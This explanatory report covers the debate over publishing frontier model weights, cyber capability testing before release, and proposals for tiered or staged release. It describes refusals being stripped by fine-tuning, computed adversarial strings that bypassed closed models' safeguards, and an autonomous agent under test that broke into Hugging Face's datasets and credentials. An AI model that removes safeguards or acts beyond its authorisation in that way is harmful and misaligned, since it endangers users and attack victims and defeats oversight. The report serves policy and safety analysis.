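# Publishing the weights of frontier AI models: the case for and against, cyber testing before release, and who should coordinate it

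## What releasing a model's weights means and how hacking ability is tested

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow it. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. The developer sets these numbers in training, by running vast quantities of text and practice problems through the model and adjusting them whenever the output falls short. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that shape a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, has three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary three-terabyte hard drive, but running a model that size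 takes a cluster of specialised processors.

Releasing the weights means putting those files on a public site, usually the repository Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, run the model and change it. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, can now find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. This means the research community's habit of publishing weights now affects security. The debate is about whether developers should keep publishing the weights of their strongest models, and whether someone should test those models for hacking ability first.

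### Levels of access

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum with several levels of access between a secret model and a public one. At the closed end, only the developer's own staff can use the model. The next level is a hosted service, which outsiders use through a chat page or an API, the channel through which other people's software sends requests to the developer's servers. Customers see the model's answers but never its weights. A model that outsiders can reach only in this way is called closed-weight.

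A developer can also limit access to people it has checked. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to trusted cyber defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says the aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

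Zhang concedes that a simple split between open and closed models is reductive, but still draws a hard line at the point where the weights become public. After that, the developer can no longer update the filters on a copy that someone else holds, revoke that person's access to it or shut it down.

People often call downloadable models "open source", but the label usually overstates what has been released. In software, open source means that outsiders get everything they need to inspect, rebuild and redistribute a program. For a language model, that would include the training code and an account of the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the required data recipe. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists OLMo, from the research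 institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI, as fully open. It describes the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron models as partly open because Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all of it.

The weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it for a new purpose, so withholding the training data provides limited security. It does prevent others from rebuilding the model or auditing what went into it. Licence terms also give developers only weak control over how a model is used. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence prohibited.

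### Who publishes and who tests

Chinese companies supply most of the open-weight models in heavy use. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series, and Zhipu AI, which goes by Z.ai outside China, makes the GLM series. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and was still publishing models in October 2026, when its V4.1 Flash headed the round-up in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

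Mistral, a French company, has published open-weight models since 2023. Among American firms, Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Amazon published those of a model named Ergo on 1 December 2026. OpenAI keeps its main GPT models closed but released an open-weight family, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

Two government bodies test such models for hacking ability and publish results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the federal standards agency.

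*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as a release-date gap, which is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the index of general ability it uses, and Ergo led the American ones. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo. Developers may have had equally good private models for longer, so these figures describe only what the public could use.

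It is less clear which open model is best at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Moonshot's model as the first with open weights to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's newest tests.

### What becomes of the safeguards

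Developers of closed models protect them in several layers, and publication does not treat the layers alike.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and because this training is stored in the weights, a casual user of a downloaded model will still encounter refusals. But anyone with the weights can easily remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a modest set of new examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. It concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make removal burdensome. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened refusals while adapting a model to a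 harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

Filters are separate programs that check requests to a model and its answers, and block what looks dangerous. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, and a business that wants to run the model responsibly may want them, but anyone else can leave them off.

A developer can monitor how its model is used only when requests pass through machines it controls. The company behind a closed model can notice that a customer has been probing somebody's network. A developer gets no such record when someone runs a copy on a private computer, and it can't ban that person because there is no account to close. Moonshot can still police its own Kimi service, and other companies that host the model for paying customers can police theirs. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*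 points out that nobody can apply these measures universally once the weights are public. A user banned by one host can go to another, or buy the hardware to run the model.

Open and closed models differ most in whether their developer can withdraw them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Taking a model off the main repositories makes it harder to find, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on. Releasing a safer successor doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker who prefers the old version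 still has it.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. This safeguard is more likely to survive fine-tuning, because the model has learned less dangerous material for fine-tuning to bring back. Casper and colleagues report mixed results. Filtering has substantially reduced what models know about biological weapons risks, and one method used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. When OpenAI's researchers tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss, they found it ineffective.

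It is unclear whether filtering training data can work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A model that was never trained on how attackers exploit memory errors will probably be poor at helping programmers fix them.

### Four kinds of test

Narrow cyber tasks each test a single skill, such as finding a flaw, reverse engineering a program (working out what it does without its source code) or breaking weak cryptography. AISI has 96 such tasks, ranging in difficulty from those a technically minded novice could solve to those that require ten or more years of professional experience. It used 70 of them in its published comparison of open and closed models and allowed five attempts at each.

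An exploit-development benchmark gives a model a known security flaw and measures how far the model gets towards an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scores models on a series of steps, from reaching the faulty code and making it crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

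Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists several ways in which the range is easier than a real attack: the model starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody defends the network, easily detected actions carry no penalty, and the designers have made sure that the attack can be completed.

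In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer trains its own model further towards the dangerous ability before release, then runs tests like those above on the altered version. The results estimate what an attacker could get the model to do by modifying its weights, which may be much more than it can do as released. OpenAI studied gpt-oss this way before publishing it, and Casper and colleagues consider tests under deliberate tampering necessary for any realistic estimate of an open model's risk.

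When testers compare open and closed models, they usually want the closed ones' safeguards turned off. UK AISI and CAISI ran the American closed models in their Kimi K3 comparison with system-level safeguards disabled, to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. Otherwise, a refused task would count as a failure even if the model could do it. Raw ability is also the fairer basis for comparison because an open model's own safeguards give it no lasting protection. However, the scores don't describe the closed models as sold, with their safeguards on. Someone with bad intentions will get much less out of a closed model than out of an open one with the same score.

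Switching off safeguards is part of elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out a model's best performance. Elicitation also includes giving the model tools and setting how many attempts and tokens it gets. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on The Last Ones. It did no special tuning for the open models it tested in mid-2026 and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

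### The last moment for testing

Testing a closed model is still useful after launch because the developer can act on the results. If outside testers find that the model can build attacks its developer had missed, the developer can tighten the filters, restrict the model to registered customers or take it down. With open weights, testing has to finish before the developer publishes them to affect what the public gets. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, when the findings could still warn defenders but could no longer change the release.

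Some publishers now wait between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, but they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn, publishing the weights twelve days after launch.

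A developer may have reasons other than safety for such an interval. Demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, which gave the company a commercial reason to let others host the model, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Zhipu, by contrast, said it was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to complete safety evaluations and security hardening, and it brought in vetted security partners for the evaluations, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Casper and colleagues recommend this general kind of staged deployment because a developer that sees unexpected uses during partial access can still change its plans.

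Two weeks is short, and a longer interval would not solve the underlying problem. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The developer of a closed model can partly compensate by correcting mistakes as they surface. A developer that publishes weights has to decide based on what its testers could get the model to do by the day of the upload, and other people will keep improving the tools and methods they use with those weights for years afterward.

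## The arguments for and against publishing weights

The benefits and dangers of publishing weights come from the same few properties of open models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists one such property, that users can run an open model on their own machines, where its developer cannot monitor them. This privacy helps a hospital protect its patients' records, but it also helps a ransomware gang hide its work. The two sides therefore agree on most of what publication does, but disagree about how much each effect matters and whether some other arrangement could bring most of the benefits at lower risk.

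### The case for publication

Many organisations hold records that they are not allowed to send to an outside company, or would rather not. Using a closed model means sending its provider the data it will work on, so if all the capable models are closed, these organisations must break their own rules or do without. Kapoor and colleagues name healthcare and finance as the obvious cases, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add sites without a reliable internet connection. That framework deserves particular attention in this debate because staff of Zhipu, a leading publisher of open weights, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

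Holding a copy of the weights also gives users control over when to change versions and what the model may refuse, and no supplier can retire their copy. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) names cost, data privacy and control as the reasons organisations adopt open-weight models, and warns that many adopters are not addressing the risks.

The privacy argument is strongest for models small enough to run in-house, and those are usually not the ones that worry security officials. Few hospitals own the cluster of processors that a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Most would have to rent one from a hosting company and send their records outside the hospital, though they could choose the host and the country.

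The argument for publishing weights that open-source programmers know best is that it lets outsiders inspect the model. A developer has commercial reasons to think well of its own model, and outsiders who see only the model's answers can check few of the developer's claims. With the weights, auditors can look for biases and hidden faults and test the model with the tools an attacker would use, which makes the developer answerable to people outside the company. *AI security has to be built in the open*, a manifesto from an industry coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance, draws on software history to argue that open source won its place in business "not by being free, but by being observable".

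Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, reply that model weights are not comparable to software. When someone finds a bug in an open-source program, other people can read the faulty lines and write a patch. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so the source of a fault is hard to locate and repairs are often partial. Seger and colleagues would rather give auditors privileged access to a closed model. That would allow much of the same inspection, but the developer would have a say in who does it. Kapoor and colleagues, who favour openness more, concede that publishing weights makes scrutiny possible but does not ensure that anyone carries it out. It also reveals nothing about the training data.

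Safety researchers need access to a model's weights and internal signals for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and an API does not normally provide this access. Other experiments need a model that does not refuse requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Replication also requires the model to stay available, and closed developers regularly retire theirs. If much safety research depends on weights, and most safety researchers work outside the few companies that hold them, publication makes that research possible. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open weights reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control, both by enabling such research and by making the public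 more aware of what AI can do. It also acknowledges the drawback that the same outsiders can use the weights to make AI more capable in general.

Seger and colleagues describe an experiment that supports both sides. Researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models comply. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Access to the weights exposed a weakness that the closed developers needed to know about, but it also produced a way around their safeguards. Seger and colleagues think structured access for vetted researchers could preserve much of the scientific benefit of publishing weights. For the strongest models, that is a fair answer, provided developers grant the access, including to their critics.

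### Defenders whom closed models refuse

An incident in July 2026 gave supporters of publication their best case. According to *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter in the newsletter *The Batch*, OpenAI researchers testing one of their systems accidentally let an autonomous agent attack Hugging Face, and the agent got into some of the site's datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff sent the attack logs to closed commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company during the analysis. They finished in hours work that would usually take days.

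One argument for publishing weights is that defenders need at least one capable model that no supplier can refuse them. Defending a system involves handling the same material as attacking one, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some defenders, and a defender in the middle of an incident has no time to negotiate an exception. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, pointed to fifteen critical bugs that Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. That figure is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case, since SiliconANGLE (2026) traces it to a claim by one developer.

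Closed developers can reasonably reply that they can adjust their refusal policies for particular customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already have registration schemes for their most cyber-capable models, so a security team that registers in advance should not face the same refusals in a crisis. This works better for a bank than for a volunteer who maintains widely used software and has never heard of the scheme.

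Advocates also conclude more from this case than it supports. Hugging Face relied on a model that had been public for weeks. Its experience is a strong reason to keep some capable open model available to defenders, but a weaker reason to publish each new and stronger model as soon as it is ready. The argument for publishing new models immediately becomes stronger if attackers keep getting better models, because last year's open model may then be too slow or too weak to help defenders.

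### Competition and national independence

Training a frontier model costs more than most companies can raise. If the few companies that can afford it keep their weights closed, everyone else must buy from them on their terms. Published weights let other firms sell access to the same model or build on it, which limits what the leaders can charge and how much power they gain. Elizabeth Seger, first author of the cautious 2023 paper and now at the Tony Blair Institute, calls preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Sacks calls the leading closed laboratories a duopoly in AI revenue and accuses them of wanting the government to remove their open competitors.

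Prices give the argument some support. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper, customisable rivals from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. The long-term effect is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to help competition among the businesses that build on them, but not in the highly concentrated markets for chips and computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the effect of open weights on market concentration a key gap in the evidence.

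Estimates of the broader economic benefit rely mostly on analogy. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies measure open-weight models themselves. They also observe that developers may publish for strategic reasons, such as making one product cheap to raise demand for another they sell. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Dario Amodei, who urges more caution, leads Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. These commercial interests don't make either man wrong, but they are a reason to judge both positions on the evidence.

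One argument for publishing weights is that publication is permanent, which helps countries stay independent of foreign suppliers. A country that relies on a closed foreign model can lose access if the supplier or the supplier's government cuts it off, but it can keep running an open model on its own computers. Open weights therefore give countries without a frontier developer more security, and let them adapt the models to languages that a foreign company has little reason to serve. Mistral promotes its open models partly as a route to French sovereignty in AI.

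But a downloaded model becomes outdated, so a country that depends on open weights still depends on somebody to publish the next version. At present, that is usually a Chinese developer. Webster argues that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness against control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for security and controllability. If Beijing chose control, users elsewhere would keep the models they had but fall behind as closed models improved.

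### The case against publication

Opponents argue that publishing weights has no "undo" button, as Seger and colleagues put it. A developer that withholds a model by mistake can still publish it later, but one that publishes by mistake cannot withdraw the model, and people often discover what a model can do only after release. Opponents conclude that when the possible harm is severe, publishing should need stronger evidence than waiting. Tse and colleagues accept both premises, even though one of the two organisations behind their framework is known for publishing weights.

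Waiting to publish weights can also do permanent harm, since an attacker may exploit in April a flaw that a defender could have found in March. Restricting access to weights also doesn't guarantee that they stay private. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked them within a week.

Some control may also remain over very large models after their weights are published. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency, observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where they can be subject to legal demands. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Both measures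 would make copies harder to use on a large scale, though neither would recover them.

The second objection is that users may be able to cheaply remove a model's safeguards, such as its refusals. If they can, a developer has to judge the model by what it can do without them. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups by skill and resources, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like a developer's own. They point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download. Counting the people who could strip a model themselves therefore understates how many can use a stripped one.

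Closed models' safeguards can also fail. Users find prompts that bypass them, known as jailbreaks, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models in ways that weaken refusals. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and call for comparing open models with closed ones whose safeguards are judged by how they work in practice. They are right, but the comparison still tends to favour closed models on safeguards. Developers of closed models can block a jailbreak once they learn of it, and NTIA judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

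The third objection is that developers cannot see how published weights are misused, so they can neither stop the misuse nor learn from it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that investigators find it harder to trace an attack to a particular open model. As a result, society loses both a deterrent to misuse and an early warning of it.

Monitoring for hacking, though, was never as good as this suggests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that asking a model to find a flaw in a program is not in itself misuse. The same request may come from the program's owner or from a thief, and the developer has to guess which. The filters that turned Hugging Face away misclassified its requests. For open models, Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes such as studying the abuse of similar closed models and watching the altered versions that people post in public,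 but they admit that these do not fully replace monitoring.

The last objection is that publishing a model that can find security flaws with little effort would help attackers more than defenders, even if both downloaded it on the same day. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to fix every flaw on every machine. The model would give attackers many more tries, and a few successful runs may be enough to do serious damage.

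Kapoor and colleagues accept the asymmetry but dispute the conclusion. Defenders can run the same tools on their own systems first, and they know those systems better. They also layer their defences, so a single flaw is rarely enough for an attack to succeed. Zhipu gave an example of defensive use when it announced GLM-5.3. According to eWeek, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, though the ledger only helps if someone fixes them.

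Much of this disagreement is about how easily flaws can be repaired. Seger and colleagues use questions from Shevlane and Dafoe, who ask whether attackers and defenders could have got the knowledge anyway, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how fast it will spread. For ordinary software the answers usually favour openness, because a patch closes the hole and automatic updates deliver it to users. Seger and colleagues tentatively expect the opposite for AI models, because their faults are hard to fix cleanly. But a model used for hacking mostly attacks ordinary software, which people can patch. Their argument is therefore weaker for cyberattacks than for some other harms, at least where owners install updates promptly. Old equipment that no longer receives updates remains exposed.

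### The marginal-risk test

Several of these replies depend on what open models are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues turned that comparison into a six-step test of marginal risk, by which they mean the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and other existing technology already allow. Marginal risk can be large, despite the name. They applied the test to one cyber threat, the automated discovery of software flaws, as things stood in February 2024.

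1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the harm, the method and the people who might use it. Here individuals, small groups or state-backed teams use a tool to find flaws they can exploit.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers had automated tools long before open language models. Fuzzers bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free testing toolkit, helps find flaws too.
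3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders can run those tools first, layer their protections, and pay outsiders rewards for reporting bugs.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. Closed models allowed better monitoring, but it was unclear whether their developers could tell good uses from bad.
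5. *Ask how easily defences could adapt.* Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had put them into its malware-detection service.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

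Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but when they applied the same procedure to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the procedure's six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyber risk. An incomplete study might still be right, they noted, but it could not by itself establish that open models had made things worse.

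The procedure has held up better than the 2024 verdict. Step four needs a new answer because open models are now much better at this work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu itself gave the warning about GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained on cyber tasks. The first assumption in step six also looks weaker, since defenders' access to the best closed tools now depends partly on vendor approval.

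Even a complete analysis would not determine what a developer should do. Kapoor and colleagues say that their test does not weigh risks against benefits or account for what would be lost by not releasing a model. It also cannot assess a danger that nobody has thought of.

### When small risks add up

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a marginal-risk assessment. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology, and from open models already in circulation. The last comparison is awkward because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

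Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected damage by less than 10% over what existing models already make possible. If ten developers in turn publish models that each add 7%, every release passes, but expected damage nearly doubles (1.07^10 ≈ 1.97) without anyone having decided to allow that total increase.

Small increases in risk from successive models can add up, which the *International AI Safety Report* compares to the frog in slowly heating water. It proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then measuring each increase against that limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies use inconsistent baselines. Some comparisons start from the world before modern AI, and others from a world that already contains the riskiest existing models. With the second baseline, each new model can look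 safe even as the total risk keeps rising.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts that OpenAI released gpt-oss after deciding it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models, open or closed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A developer applying the same test a month later would have passed more easily, because it would have had more models to compare its own with.

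Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that it correctly describes what one developer's decision changes. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, holding back another prevents little harm, and it would be odd to blame the later developer for all the accumulated risk. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects this, arguing that "everyone else is doing it" rarely excuses putting lives in danger and that developers who reason this way undermine the agreement on restraint that would make holding back worthwhile.

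*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also warns that a company may wrongly assume it can relax its protections without adding risk because a rival has done so, and that one company doing this could lead many others to follow at once. A developer deciding about one model needs to know its marginal effect, but a government deciding how much danger to accept needs to know the total, which a series of favourable marginal assessments will not provide.

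### From the debate of 2023 to the debate of 2026

In 2023 the argument was largely about models that did not exist yet. Seger and colleagues thought that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits until then, but that some highly capable models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to publish, at least at first. Such models might become safe to publish once society's defences had improved.

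In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of openly published model weights, and NTIA delivered it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. The agency considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it judged that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It found the marginal effect of published weights on cyber risk unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It also saw benefits for defence and for safety research.

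NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, including on how far open models trailed closed ones, evaluate it, and restrict access if the risks grew. The agency recognized that the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek published R1.

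Three things have changed since then. Seger and colleagues' forecast has largely come true for hacking, since an open developer has itself described a model as dangerous enough to delay. The leading publishers are now mostly Chinese, so an American ban on publication, the strictest option NTIA considered, would not stop the releases that matter most. The division between open and cautious developers is also less clear. Anthropic still argues, in a September 2026 report, that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. But Zhipu, which released that model, has endorsed a framework under which some models should not be released at all.

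### Release in tiers

A middle position replaces the choice between open and closed with several levels of release. Özcan and colleagues set out a framework for this in *Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and posted to a research archive in February 2026. They argue that a model should become more open only as its developer shows that this is safe, regardless of the developer's ideals or commercial interests.

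Most models would stay fully open under the proposal. If a frontier model crossed a set safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would share the weights only with researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank grants access to medical data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without holding the weights. Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. Developers would not release a model that was unsafe at every level of access.

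Özcan and colleagues also reviewed what developers were doing in mid-2025. They relied on public documents and an earlier assessment by their own think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, and did not question the companies. They found no common standard for deciding when to publish. Meta had released its most advanced Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Mistral offered a framework for moderating inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had postponed its open model for safety reasons, but did so under an internal standard with no outside oversight.

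Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's closed model Opus 4 with DeepSeek's open model R1. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible aid to building weapons of mass destruction, while R1 scored higher on general benchmarks and carried few restrictions. The comparison is suggestive at most because, as they acknowledge, a general benchmark does not measure the danger that worried Anthropic. But it does show that one company could hold back a model as too risky while another published one of similar general ability.

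Tse and colleagues apply the idea by sorting models into three zones. A model falls in the green zone and gets a full release if its risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile modification. Developers stage or restrict the release of models in the yellow zone and suspend publication of those in the red zone. Tse and colleagues set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because more people can alter an open model and nobody oversees how they use it. The thresholds also depend on how well society can absorb the harm, so better defences could move a model from yellow to green.

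Two parts of the scheme look fragile. Restricted downloads are only as secure as the least careful recipient, as Meta learned with LLaMA. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks the further a model is below the closed frontier, so as the frontier rises, a model that would have had the most intensive review two years earlier could qualify for the lightest. They recognise the problem of accumulation and ask for periodic reviews of whether the thresholds still make sense, but they leave those reviews to developers.

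De Gregorio would restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. A developer might publish the core weights but require a licence or identity check for the components most useful for attacks. He concedes that this is technically challenging. It may be hardest to do for hacking, because the abilities used for attack and defence overlap.

The closest practical example so far is the staged release of GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues cite. It still ended with the weights available to everyone. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before GLM-5.3.

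## Formal models of whether withholding weights buys time

Proposals to delay publication for longer than GLM-5.3's two weeks depend on defenders being able to use the delay to prepare. How much defenders gain depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model some other way, and on what defenders do before then.

### The preparation window

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains how such a window arises. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, and developers with smaller budgets follow as the cost falls. By then the leader has used the same improvements to build a more capable model.

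The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", which the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* defines as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than relying on keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and also blocks good uses.

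AISI applies the idea to open weights, describing the lag of open models behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. Many defenders cannot use those systems. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also sees a possible window for defenders in the lag, but warns that the benefit depends on who counts as a defender.

### Who has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. If attackers have another way and most defenders don't, the restriction mainly delays the defenders. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the related argument that restricting access may reduce visibility without reducing risk proportionally.

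Commey imagines a laboratory that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence, and three groups that might use it. Sophisticated adversaries (S) include state agencies and organised criminals. If the laboratory withholds the model, they can steal the weights, build their own model, buy access through a middleman, use a model released abroad, or distil the hosted model by training another model on its answers. Opportunistic adversaries (O) have few of these options, and their numbers grow as access gets easier. Distributed defenders (D) are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect software.

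The laboratory can choose among four policies. Under controlled access (C), it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. Under a defender-first window, P(τ), selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets the weights after a time τ. The laboratory can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards (O_g) or with minimal restrictions (O_0).

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute at time T_S and defenders get one at time T_D, both of which are random. Commey assumes exponential waiting times, so the chance of getting a substitute in the coming month is the same however long the wait has already lasted. The substitution rates are λ_S and λ_D per year, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. A rate of 0.95 means an average wait of about 1.05 years. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute,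 its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

Commey then writes social welfare under a policy r as

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b_r is the flow of benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and H_r is the flow of expected harm. The discount rate ρ gives later benefits and harms less weight. I_r is a one-time cost for losses that persist because nobody can recall published weights. The harm is

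H_r(t) = E[h(Δ_r(t))] + m_r

Δ_r(t) = Δ_0 + q_S X_S,r(t) − (q_D + η n_r) X_D,r(t)

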